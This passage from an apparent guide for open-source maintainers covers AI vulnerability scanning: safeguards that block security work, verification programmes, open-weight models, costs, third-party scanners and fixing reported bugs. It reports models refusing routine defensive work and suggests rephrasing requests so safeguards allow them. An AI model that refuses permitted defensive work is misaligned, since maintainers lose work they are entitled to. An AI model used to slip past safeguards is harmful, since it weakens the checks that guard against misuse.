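| Open-weight models | Anyone with suitable hardware | No company checks the requests |

Access to a commercial model can also stop suddenly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, but US export controls soon interrupted access to them. The government imposed the controls because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the models returned on 1 July. A project that could switch models easily would have lost little during the interruption.

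### When safeguards interrupt a scan

Anthropic's guidance is unclear on whether maintainers can use public models to scan their own code. In October, its help page *Cyber Verification Program* listed finding vulnerabilities in your own source code as something anyone could do with these models. It warned that safeguards might interrupt other work, such as checking whether an exploit works. But *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an Anthropic announcement from the same month, describes the safeguards on public models as conservative and says they "block most cyber work".

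In Mozilla's loop, a model's safeguards are most likely to block the agent when it writes the test case, because a file that crashes a program looks much the same whether its author wants to fix the program or attack it. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* describes a chart from the June launch in which Mythos 5 scores 83.8% on CyberGym and Fable 5, the same model with safeguards, scores zero. CyberGym asks a model to write an input that triggers a bug, which is very close to what Mozilla asks of its agent.

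The safeguards have loosened since then. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests. The figure covers all users, so it doesn't show how often Fable would interrupt a maintainer's scan. Before those versions, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, had routine defensive work redirected in early tests of Fable 5, according to Pixee's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

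Opus 4.8 answers redirected requests, and the user gets a notice. It is two versions newer than the model that found the 22 Firefox vulnerabilities, so it may well be good enough, provided its own safeguards allow the work. An unattended harness should log every switch and every refusal. Otherwise, the maintainer may think that Fable searched a file when Opus 4.8 did most of the searching, or mistake a refusal for a clean result.

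It also makes sense to ask for only what the project needs. Carlini's prompts ask for an exploitable vulnerability, but a maintainer can instead honestly ask for a regression test for their own project, in the form of a small input that makes AddressSanitizer report an error. If a safeguard blocks that request, the maintainer can write the test by hand from the model's explanation of the bug. Repeating the trial on an old, fixed bug will show whether a model's safeguards let the whole loop run.

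### Getting verified

A maintainer who keeps getting blocked can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's verification programme has had three tiers since October, and the lowest, Defense Access, is open to individuals. The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists open-source maintainers among its intended users. Every tier includes Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, so the strongest Claude models are no longer limited to large organisations.

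An individual needs:

- a paid Claude plan, or a paid account for Anthropic's programming interface
- a passport or other government photo ID, and possibly a live selfie
- a description of their security work
- multi-factor login, such as a password plus a code from a phone

Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven. The company keeps data from everyone in the programme to monitor for misuse, so it will hold details of a project's unfixed bugs.

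From 15 December 2026, Defense Access requires a phishing-resistant login method and no longer allows long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. A harness that relies on such a key will have to change. On the Pro, Max and Ultra plans, access turns on automatically after approval, so these plans are probably simpler for someone working alone. Pro users pay extra to use Mythos.

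Defense Access covers checking whether a vulnerability is real, which is what Mozilla's loop does. Developing exploits requires a higher tier that accepts only organisations. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work. The ID check will also put off maintainers who contribute under a pseudonym.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI gave unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Liu mentions enrolling in the programme in a personal blog post, *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, so it isn't only for large organisations.

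Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that these programmes give two companies a say in who can use the best tools to defend their software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) defends the limits by arguing that the greatest danger comes from users who can give a model any instruction they like. That's a reasonable concern, but a maintainer whose application fails still has to find another model.

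### Open-weight models

A project doesn't need permission to use an open-weight model. No company can withdraw a copy that somebody has already downloaded, and a project that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to send its unfixed bugs to anyone. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training. The largest models also need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so a small project would usually have to rent a machine or pay a hosting company, which would then see the code.

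There is less evidence about how well they find bugs. Epoch AI mentions a claim by AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Epoch AI doesn't say whether AISLE showed the models the faulty function or made them find it, and this makes a big difference. Suppose a model always recognises a faulty function but flags one in every hundred sound ones. It would pass a test that showed it only the faulty function, but it would raise about 150 false alarms on OpenSSL, which has about 15,000 functions.

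In Ament, Edelman and Barry's experiments, an open-weight model turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. These experiments have a similar limit, because a fix shows roughly where the bug was. Opus 4.6 had no such hint in Anthropic's Firefox study.

A harness can make up for some of this weakness. If it requires a failing test for every finding, most of the 150 false alarms will use computer time instead of the maintainer's. A cheap model can also search the same file many times. But neither helps with a bug the model can't understand. New open-weight models come out often, so a maintainer who wants to use one should try two or three on an old bug before choosing.

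### What a weaker model leaves for attackers

Someone with a better model may find vulnerabilities that a project's own scan missed. Anthropic's test on published vulnerabilities gives a rough idea of how many. If a project had 100 vulnerabilities and the models did as well on them as in the test, Opus 5.5 would miss about 19 and Mythos 5.2 about 10. An attacker, who might need only one vulnerability, could then use Mythos 5.2 to find at least eight that a project using Opus 5.5 had missed.

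The gap could be larger in practice because maintainers use Opus with its safeguards on. Repeated scans should narrow it, since Cloudflare's experience suggests that a single scan doesn't find every flaw a model is able to find.

Few attackers are likely to have Mythos 5.2 yet, since Anthropic checks who uses it. But Anthropic described Project Glasswing as a way to give defenders time before similar models became widely available or reached malicious actors. A project that scanned its code in May with the best public model at the time should scan it again with a newer one.

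None of this is a good reason to wait for a better model. If a public model can find a bug, so can anyone who pays to use that model, including attackers. Stenberg thought somebody else would probably have found the same flaws if curl hadn't asked for its 45 reports. Fixing such bugs first leaves attackers with the ones that take a stronger model or more work to find.

A maintainer can start with the public model they already pay for while applying for Defense Access. If Anthropic approves the application, the maintainer can scan the same files again with Mythos 5.2. The second scan will give them some idea of how much the first one missed in their code, which no published benchmark measures.

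## What a scan costs

Mozilla hasn't said what it paid to scan Firefox. Others have reported spending between about $5 and just under $20,000 on similar work, but some searched far more code than others, and some counted only the successful searches. A maintainer will get a better estimate by working out what one run costs and how many runs the project needs.

### The price of one run

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a piece of text about four characters long. Anthropic charges five times as much for the tokens a model writes (output) as for those it reads (input). But an agent reads far more than it writes, because the model retains nothing between steps. At each step, the harness sends it the whole run so far, including the source code, earlier tests and crash reports.

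Ordinary coding sessions give an idea of the ratio of input to output. In AgentX, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis made from real sessions, the median session took 43 turns, with medians of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens per turn (vLLM, 2026). Providers keep recent input in a cache and charge much less when the model reads it again. In a typical session, 92.6% of the input came from the cache (SemiAnalysis, *AgentX v1.0 methodology*).

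At the prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* in early October 2026, a session like this with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost a little under $4:

| Tokens in one step | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 131,500 from the cache | $0.20 | 2.6 cents |
| 10,500 new ones, which also go into the cache | $5 | 5.3 cents |
| 444 of output | $20 | 0.9 cents |
| Total for one step | | 8.8 cents |
| Total for 43 steps | | $3.77 |

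Without the cache, a scan would cost about $25. The standard cache lasts five minutes, so a program that takes longer than that to build or test can make a scan much more expensive. After such a pause, a step would cost about 70 cents instead of 9. A maintainer with a slow build can pay more to keep the text cached for an hour.

The rough guide in Anthropic's reference harness leads to a similar figure. It estimates that each agent will use about 10,000 new input tokens and 2,000 output tokens a minute. With Opus 5.5, that costs 9 cents a minute, or $2.70 for half an hour, plus perhaps a dollar for cached input.

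$4 is a reasonable estimate for one run, though a hard bug can take many more steps than an ordinary coding job. The same session would cost about $1.20 with Claude Haiku 4.5, $2.50 with Sonnet 5.5 and $8 with Fable 5.1. Sonnet's main prices are half of Opus's, but it saves only about a third here because cached input costs the same for both models.

The cost of a whole scan is then:

**files × runs per file × cost per run + computer time**

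Computer time is usually a small part of the cost of a scan. Anthropic charges 5 cents an hour for a container after 1,550 free hours a month, and maintainers can scan a small library on their own machines. Firefox takes much longer to build and test, so Mozilla's fleet of virtual machines may have cost much more.

*Finding Security Bugs in OSS with LLMs on a Budget*, an article from May 2026, uses the same calculation for the Linux kernel, multiplying 80,000 files by five runs per file and 10 cents per run to get $40,000. The 10 cents is an assumption, and it looks low for an agent that builds and runs tests. At $4 a run, the kernel would cost $1.6 million. However, a project doesn't have to search every file equally. Carlini and colleagues first had Claude score each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then started with the highest scores.

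### What other people paid

Carlini and colleagues gave the most useful figures in April 2026, for scans with Mythos Preview. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000, an average of less than $20 each. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. The run that found the most serious OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed.

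There are fewer figures for public models, and most come with less detail:

- The Insight Tech APAC Blog (2026) describes a review of several projects with Claude Opus 4.7 in April. It used about 310 Australian dollars of extra credits on top of a subscription. The largest codebase took the least time, because the work depended more on how many places an attacker could reach than on the number of lines.
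- Also in April, crypto.jobs' *Security Researchers Reproduce Anthropic's Mythos Vulnerability Findings for Under $30* (2026) reported scans with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at less than $30 each. These researchers were reproducing bugs that Anthropic had already announced, which is easier than finding new ones.
- A search of Django and FastAPI, two popular Python web frameworks, led to three CVEs for about $5 of model use and earned $2,418 in bounties. This comes second-hand from a security vendor's page, *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*.

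The $5 search that found three vulnerabilities shows that a scan can succeed cheaply, but it's a poor basis for a budget because people are much less likely to write about a $5 search that finds none.

At the other extreme, Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* estimates that scanning continuously with the model could cost about $41,700 a month for each full-time employee. A small project has no reason to scan continuously.

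Software faults can also make a scan cost more. OpenAI released a free security scanner in late July 2026, but according to *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner*, a failed scan has to start again at full price and the tool's cost limit doesn't cap spending. It's safer to save the results after each file and prepay only what the project can afford to lose.

### The price of a confirmed bug

Most runs find nothing, and the project pays for those too. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Opus 4.6 produced a crash in just under 4% of its runs and Mythos Preview in about 9%. All the projects came from OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service, so fuzzers had probably already found many of the easy crashes. A project that has never used a fuzzer may see more crashes.

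If a run costs $4 and 4% of runs produce a crash, each crash costs $100. Somebody then has to check what the crash means. An Anthropic update on Project Glasswing covered 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The reviewers, mostly outside security firms, judged 90.6% of them to be real and 62.4% to be as serious as rated.

Curl's maintainers were much stricter with their November report, accepting only five of the 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The choice of rate therefore makes a huge difference to the price:

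| What the project gets | Share used | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| A run | | $4 |
| A crash | 4% of runs | $100 |
| A real bug | 90.6% of findings | $110 |
| A serious vulnerability, at the Glasswing rate | 62.4% of findings | $160 |
| A vulnerability of any severity, at curl's rate | 5 of 45 findings | $900 |

These figures are rough because the shares come from different models and different code. They also don't account for duplicates. If three runs crash the program through the same bug, the project has paid $300 for one bug.

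The OpenBSD scan found several dozen problems besides the most serious one. If "several dozen" means 40, each finding cost up to $500. The most serious bug cost $50 if only the run that found it counts, or $20,000 if the other 999 runs count too. They should count, because a project that wants to find such a bug also has to pay for the runs that miss it.

### A budget for 40 files

Cloudflare found that a single run misses bugs, so the maintainers of a library with 40 source files might search each file three times. With Opus 5.5, at $4 per search, those 120 searches would cost $480.

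At a 4% success rate, the maintainers can expect about five crashes. Having a fresh agent check each one adds about $20. Even if every run took an hour in a rented container, the computer time would add only $6. The maintainers should plan for about $500 in total.

The cost per run is the least certain number in this estimate. Anthropic's OpenBSD runs cost at most $20 each, and at that price the same scan would come to $2,400. The maintainers can check the estimate by scanning three or four different files once each, which should cost under $20 in total if the estimate is right. Judging by the Insight Tech APAC projects, the number of lines is a poor guide to the cost.

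There are several ways to bring the $480 down:

| Plan | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 searches every file three times | 120 | $480 |
| A project with a threat model saves a fifth, as at Apache | 120 | $384 |
| A cheap model ranks the files, and Opus skips the lowest ten | 90 | $360 |
| Haiku 5.5 makes the first pass and Opus the other two | 120 | $344 |
| Opus searches only six changed files | 18 | $72 |

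The plan with Haiku 5.5 uses prices from *Claude API Pricing 2026*, a consultancy's guide. Haiku 5.5 came out on 7 October and costs 50 cents per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for prompts over 100,000 tokens. If its cache discounts match those of Haiku 4.5, a run costs about 60 cents. Shorter prompts cost a fifth as much per token, so a harness that keeps its prompts short can save more.

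Replacing a third of the Opus runs saves $136, but the stronger model then checks each file only twice. For 40 files, this seems a poor trade. The cheap model is better used to rank the files. If they average 5,000 tokens, Haiku 5.5 can read all 40 for about 2 cents. The maintainers should still include a few low-ranked files in the scan, in case Haiku misjudges one.

Cheap models matter more to an organisation with hundreds of repositories. The Apache Software Foundation has built an audit pipeline in which a light model does the bulk filtering, a medium one lists what the code contains and a heavy one does the difficult analysis. The two lighter models can run on Apache's own machines.

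Apache's saving would be worth $96 for this library, but Apache used a different model, Mythos 5, so the saving may not be exactly the same with Opus.

Scanning only changed code may not make each run cheaper, because the agent still has to read the surrounding code and test possible flaws. The saving comes from doing fewer runs, and it disappears if the code changes often. Scanning ten releases a year with six changed files each would cost $720, while scanning each of 300 patches a year once would cost $1,200. A small project can save money by scanning before each release instead of after every patch, and by skipping changes that only affect documentation. Apache also plans to reuse earlier results in repeat scans.

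### Is it worth waiting for lower prices?

Roodman and Bye estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 28 September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025, and the cost fell to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. The fall is fastest when a level of performance is new and slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years.

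If security scanning followed the same trend, the price of the $480 scan would change like this:

| When the project scans | At 13-fold a year | At 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $480 | $480 |
| In three months | about $250 | about $330 |
| In a year | about $37 | about $100 |

The cost of a scan may not follow the downward trend in prices. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill, none of which tested security work. One commenter on the shorter article argued that the cost of finished, checked work would fall much more slowly, because it includes retries, verification and a person's approval. This applies strongly to bug scans, since cheaper tokens don't help a maintainer understand a crash any faster.

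The trend also describes the price of a fixed level of performance. Prices fall much less for people who always use the newest model. Claude Opus 5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and Opus 5.5 costs a fifth less. Next year, $480 will probably buy a better scan, but a scan with the best public model is unlikely to cost as little as $37.

For the 40-file library, waiting a year would save at most about $440 but leave users exposed for that year to bugs the project could already have found. Prices also fall for attackers, so by the time the scan costs $37, almost anyone could afford to search the library. Mozilla's advice to start now is sound for a library this size, especially because a first scan also produces a harness that works with later models.

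Breunig (2026) pointed out in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that Mythos Preview did better in British government tests the more tokens it used. If that continues without limit, defenders will have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers do. That would put a volunteer with $500 at a disadvantage, but defenders have advantages that a comparison of budgets leaves out. A fix protects every user who installs it, while each attacker has to pay for their own search. The defender's next scan also starts from code with fewer bugs.

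Waiting makes more sense for the later parts of a large scan. A project whose full scan would cost $20,000 could spend $2,000 now on the files that handle untrusted data and scan the rest in six months. If prices fell at the 13-fold rate, the remaining $18,000 would then drop to about $5,000. The maintainers would also have had six months to fix the flaws from the first scan.

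## Having someone else run the scan

Maintainers can also let someone else run and pay for the scan, which gives them a restricted model's results without access to the model. In August 2026 Anthropic described this as much less risky than direct access, because users receive only a particular output, such as a patch. A company can therefore run its strongest model on the code of people it has never vetted.

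Anthropic launched its own free service of this kind for open-source projects, OSS Scanner, on 8 October 2026. OSS Scanner produced the November report of 45 supposed vulnerabilities, of which curl's team confirmed five.

### Why nobody checks the reports first

Anthropic was already scanning open-source projects that hadn't asked for it. In that older process, people review the findings before maintainers hear about them, and by 2 November Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities.

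But the reviewers can't keep up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that six months of scanning produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two years, even if the models found nothing more.

Some organisations didn't want to wait and asked for everything the model had found in their software, even findings nobody had reviewed (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). OSS Scanner meets that request by sending the model's reports straight to the maintainers.

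Cornelißen (2026) argues in *OSS Scanner* that Anthropic has solved its own problem by passing the checking on to maintainers, and that whether this also solves their problem depends on how much time they have. The criticism is fair, but only projects that enrol take on the extra work. Others can still receive reviewed reports if Anthropic happens to scan them.

### From enrolment to the first reports

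Enrolment and scanning go roughly like this:

1. A core maintainer opens a pull request (a proposed change) in the scanner's public GitHub repository. It includes a build file, so that the scanner can compile the project.
2. Anthropic decides whether to accept the project.
3. The maintainers can give the scanner guidance on what to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and what kind of patch they would find useful.
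4. Anthropic scans the code on its own machines, offline.
5. The maintainers get an email with a bundle of reports. Each explains a suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and some propose a patch.
6. Later scans look for new flaws and for old ones that the first scan missed.

*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the time between scans depends on demand and how widely people use the project, among other things. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has officially said how often it rescans or exactly which model it uses.

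Max Dymond, one of curl's maintainers, opened the pull request to enrol the project at the end of October, and the first email arrived early on 5 November. It contained the 45 supposed vulnerabilities, of which the scanner had rated one medium and 44 low, and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg turned the 45 into separate entries in curl's issue tracker with "a little scripting and lots of manual fiddling", and spread the work over several days to make it easier on the team.

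He complains that the reports were far too long, even for simple bugs. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through the report and write the fix themselves. One patch would have replaced correct code with code that contained the vulnerability the report warned about, so a maintainer who merged it without understanding it would have made curl less safe.

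Security researchers commonly give a project 90 days to fix a vulnerability before they publish the details. Anthropic sets no such deadline for OSS Scanner's unchecked findings, but if it later validates one through its older process, a 90-day period may begin when it tells the maintainers. Having no deadline lets volunteers fix the worst flaws first and leave the rest until they have time, although the unfixed flaws are no less dangerous in the meantime.

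A project that gets too many reports can pause them. It can also opt out and go back to receiving only reports that people have reviewed.

### How accurate the reports are

Before the launch, penetration testers (people who break into systems with the owner's permission) checked 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. The findings covered 48 projects.

| Result | Findings | Share |
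|---|---|---|
| Met Anthropic's standard for disclosure | 85 | 88% |
| Real, but a duplicate of a known issue or another finding | 11 | 11% |
| Invalid | 1 | 1% |

One invalid finding in 97 is very good for reports that no person has filtered. Duplicates still make work for maintainers, who have to read each one, trace the cause and recognise the bug. This can take as long as checking a new report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, which explains the company's public disclosure figures, counts duplicates as true positives, along with findings that maintainers decide not to fix. By that definition, 96 of the 97 were true positives, but only 85 were both new to the project and worth disclosing.

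The test covered only high and critical findings, so it is weak evidence about a report like curl's, in which every finding was medium or low. Curl's maintainers agreed that 41 of the 45 findings in their report described a real problem, which isn't far below the rate in the test, but they didn't think most of the problems were vulnerabilities. Anthropic itself warns that reports can overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong, and curl's team disagreed with the scanner's report on those points.

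Penetration testers also judge findings differently from maintainers. They can confirm that an attack works, but may not know that the documentation tells users never to call the function that way. The test didn't measure how many vulnerabilities the scanner missed or how long each report took to check. It averaged two findings per project, so it can't show what it's like to get dozens in one email.

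Maintainers of other projects have been more enthusiastic than Stenberg. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports the widely used encryption library, told Anthropic that early AI reports had been "appalling", but that Anthropic's, including raw model output, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". Arapov particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

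OpenSSL and curl are both old, important C projects with experienced security teams, so they probably disagree because they received different kinds of reports. A working exploit for a serious flaw saves an engineer days, but a long report about a flaw that no user has ever run into can take more time than it's worth, even if it is accurate. Stenberg is grateful for the bug reports but says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

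### Which projects qualify

Anthropic's scanning service selects projects using criteria similar to those of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, according to its Q&A page, *OSS Scanner*. OSS-Fuzz accepts established projects with a critical impact on infrastructure and user security. Its criteria include whether a remote attacker could reach the code and how many people and other projects depend on it.

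Anthropic also considers a project's age, how often it changes, its licence, its usage statistics and its GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. It also considers the project's criticality score, which the Open Source Security Foundation calculates from signs of importance such as the number of contributors. Brand-new projects don't usually qualify, and neither do most forks, which are separate versions that other people develop from a copy of the code.

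These criteria make sense for a service with limited capacity, since a flaw in OpenSSL affects far more people than one in a new photo gallery. But they leave out several kinds of small project:

- A new project, even though its code may never have had a security review and its design is still easy to change.
- A specialised program with few users, such as one that a few dozen clinics use to exchange patient records. A flaw there could do serious harm, but the program will never have many stars.
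- A fork that volunteers started because the original maintainer had left, unless it has become distinct enough to qualify by itself.

A little-known library inside a popular program may have few visitors on its GitHub page even though millions of people run its code. Anthropic invites maintainers to add a short sentence explaining why their project matters for security if this isn't obvious. The maintainers of the image library in the earlier examples could name the chat program that uses it to open pictures from strangers, which is much better evidence of the risk than the number of stars.

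The service is also a poor fit for some eligible projects. Anthropic built it for those that can already keep up with verified reports of high and critical vulnerabilities and want to go further. A lone maintainer with four serious reports waiting isn't in that position, and a batch of unchecked findings would mostly distract from those four. That maintainer is better off with fewer, reviewed reports, but can't get Anthropic to review their project sooner.

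### Claude Security

Companies can use Claude Security, a commercial scanner. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run it on Mythos 5 since 21 August 2026, when the scanner was in public beta. They pay for the tokens it uses, as they do for other work with Claude.

A user selects a repository, or one directory or branch of it, and starts the scan. Claude reads the code and follows how data moves between files. Each finding comes with an explanation, ratings for severity and for Claude's confidence, and steps to reproduce the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. The user can then open Claude Code to work on a fix, but only with the models their organisation already has. Running the scan on Mythos doesn't give access to Mythos elsewhere. The scanner can also run on a schedule and prepare patches for review, as Anthropic's *Claude Security*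 describes, but a person must approve each patch before it ships.

Few volunteer projects have an Enterprise plan. When Anthropic introduced the tool as Claude Code Security in February 2026, open-source maintainers could apply for access to the preview, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Launches “Claude Code Security,” an AI Tool for Detecting and Remediating* (2026). Anthropic's August announcement mentions only Enterprise customers. It also describes the tool as one for scanning "code you own", which clearly covers a company that publishes its own open-source software. A company that only uses a volunteer's library would be wise to ask both Anthropic and the volunteer before scanning it.

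### Grants and foundations

On the same day in August, Anthropic announced the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund. The fund supports organisations that help open-source maintainers, and Anthropic said it would start with a few large pilot grants. A project with two maintainers therefore can't expect a grant of its own, but might get help from an organisation that has one. The grants are for patching known vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that others can copy, and trying designs that resist whole classes of attack.

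The fund pays in Claude credits. At the $480 estimated earlier for a 40-file library, $35 million would pay for about 73,000 such scans. The credits wouldn't pay maintainers to review the results, and Anthropic itself ran short of reviewers' time. TNW (2026) reports that models in Project Glasswing had found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month and that patching couldn't keep pace. Credits can help if an agent drafts the patches, but somebody still has to review them.

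Cash donations have been smaller. Through Glasswing, Anthropic gave $4 million directly to open-source security organisations. It also gave credits to the security foundations in the programme and supported two joint efforts to fix vulnerabilities, Akrites and Gold Eagle.

A foundation can give its projects access to an AI model as well as money. The Apache Software Foundation did this when it scanned its projects with Mythos 5. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, also supplied it with a ready-made skill for writing threat models. This may be the best arrangement for a project that already belongs to a foundation, because the people running the scan can also discard findings that don't fit the software. But joining a foundation means changing how a project is run, which is a lot to take on just for a scan.

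Going through a foundation doesn't guarantee access either. Curl waited for access through the Linux Foundation and never got it. A project can instead find someone who already has the model, as curl did, and this has become easier now that individuals can get verified for newer Mythos models. According to Anthropic's August announcement, the verification programme covers systems that people are authorised to protect, so the maintainers should give their permission in writing.

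### Free scans from other companies

Knostic, the company behind OpenAnt, offers to run that tool on open-source projects for free. In *Free LLM-based Vulnerability Scans for Open Source Projects*, Evron invites maintainers to ask by email and promises scans first come, first served. The offer covers Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Go, PHP, C and C++. Evron sets no minimum age or number of users, so new and little-known projects can ask too. The invitation is undated, so it's worth checking that the offer still stands.

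Maintainers should ask Knostic to save the tests, which OpenAnt normally deletes. They should also ask who will see the findings and how long Knostic will keep them. Knostic offers the free scans partly to advertise its products, which protect coding agents, but this doesn't hurt a project if the reports are good.

Google's OSS-Fuzz runs fuzzers for the projects it accepts, and Anthropic modelled OSS Scanner on it. Fuzzers and language models tend to find different bugs, so an eligible C project has good reason to join both. The fuzzers can also use the test cases that agents write as new starting inputs.

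The free scanning tools from OpenAI and GitHub don't replace having someone else run the scan, because maintainers have to run them themselves. OpenAI scans some projects on its own initiative, including Firefox, but the maintainers of a small library can't count on theirs being chosen.

| Route | Who can use it | What the project has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OSS Scanner | Established projects that matter for security | Check every report |
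| Claude Security | Anthropic's Enterprise customers | Start the scan, pay for it, and check the results |
| Defender Advantage Fund | Organisations that help maintainers | Find such an organisation |
| A foundation's scan | The foundation's own projects | Explain what the software trusts, and check the results |
| OpenAnt's free scan | Any open-source project in a supported language | Ask, wait, and check the results |
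| OSS-Fuzz | Projects that meet criteria much like OSS Scanner's | Write small programs that feed inputs to the code |

### What a project gives up

A maintainer who scans their own code decides when to do it and how much to search. They can scan one file, deal with the results and stop for the summer, or scan everything that has changed a week before a release. An enrolled project gets its first results in one bundle, and gets more when Anthropic decides to rescan. Curl's team received 68 findings and reached a first verdict on 45 of them within days. A maintainer who has six hours a week and needs three hours per finding would need 34 weeks to get through the same 68.

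Maintainers give up less privacy than it seems by having Anthropic run the scan. Open-source code is already public, so only the list of unfixed bugs is worth protecting. Anthropic has that list if it runs the scan, but maintainers who run their own scan with Claude also send Anthropic the code, the suspected flaws and the working tests. Only an open-weight model run on the project's own machine keeps the findings private.

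Maintainers who scan with a personal account should also check its settings. Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that since 25 September 2025, Claude.ai's privacy policy has allowed Anthropic to train models on users' inputs and Claude's answers unless users turn this off. A new model takes months to reach users, and the project should have fixed the bug by then, so the risk of the model revealing an unfixed bug is probably slight, but turning the setting off takes only a minute. Wheeler describes the policy for Claude.ai accounts, so a project that worries about training should ask Anthropic before enrolling what it does with OSS Scanner's findings.

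Maintainers also learn less from a scan they didn't run. OSS Scanner sends them reports of suspected flaws, but not the agent's logs. If maintainers get no report about a file, they can't check whether the agent searched it properly. They also can't see which attacks failed, whereas Mozilla's engineers could with the frozen prototypes.

On the other hand, the maintainers need no harness, isolated machine or budget, and they get a stronger model than many of them could otherwise use. They can also keep much of the benefit by adding each working reproducer to the project's tests once the fix is out. This is an excellent option for an established project that has time to read the reports.

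Even such a project should scan one or two files itself before it enrols. This costs less than $10 at the earlier estimate of $4 a run, and shows the maintainers how long they need to check and fix a finding. They can also write the page on what the software trusts and reuse it, especially the part that separates vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, as guidance for the scanner. Projects that don't qualify need the same page and trial run, and can then continue their own scan while they wait for an answer from Knostic.

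## Fixing what the scans find

Somebody has to fix the bugs a scan finds, no matter who runs it. Mozilla's engineers wrote that every bug "requires care and attention to properly fix", and more than 100 people contributed code to their effort. In a project with two maintainers, those two do all the work, so the number of bugs they can fix depends on how many hours each fix takes.

### What a fix involves

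In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes how he handles vulnerability reports to curl. He verifies the claim, judges how much it matters, writes a patch, works out when the bug entered the code and writes an advisory explaining the problem to users. Along the way he discusses the report with the person who sent it and the rest of curl's security team.

Even a one-line patch can be hard to get right. In the invented image library, a picture 65,536 pixels wide and 16,385 high makes the size calculation in new_image wrap around, so the library reserves far too little memory. The maintainers want new_image to reject any picture that needs more than 256 MB. They could write the check in at least three ways:

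| Check | The picture above | A picture 1,073,741,824 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Is width × height × 4 over the limit? | Accepts it, because the result has already wrapped to 262,144 bytes | Accepts it, because the result wraps to 0 |
| Is height over the limit ÷ (width × 4)? | Rejects it, because only 1,024 rows would fit | Usually crashes, because width × 4 wraps to 0 and the program divides by it |
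| Is height over the limit ÷ 4 ÷ width? | Rejects it | Rejects it |

With the first version, the library still crashes on the scan's test case, so the mistake is easy to see. The test case misses the mistake in the second version, which takes a different picture to trigger. Even the third version needs a separate check for a width of zero. A maintainer who understands that the multiplication is the problem will probably think of these cases, but one who only wants the test to pass may not.

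The maintainers should also look for the same calculation elsewhere in the code. Stenberg says that as soon as curl announces a set of fixes, researchers have AI models search for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. A hasty patch can therefore lead to another report.

The maintainers then publish a release and an advisory listing the affected versions. But users are only safe once they install the new version, and a library's maintainers often can't install it for them. Staff at a large US power infrastructure company found an old copy of curl's library in a Windows system folder and asked the project to update it. Stenberg had to refuse because another application had put the file there, and replacing it without knowing how that application's developers had built it would probably have broken the application. The image library's maintainers could keep a list of programs that include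 their code and email the developers about serious fixes.

Delaying updates has become more dangerous. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) mentions experiments in which Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Distributors are speeding up in response. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Users also have more disclosed flaws to read about. In the mailing-list discussion *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Nurpmeso (2026) quotes a count of 432 new entries in about 31 hours in July.

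### How many reported bugs get fixed

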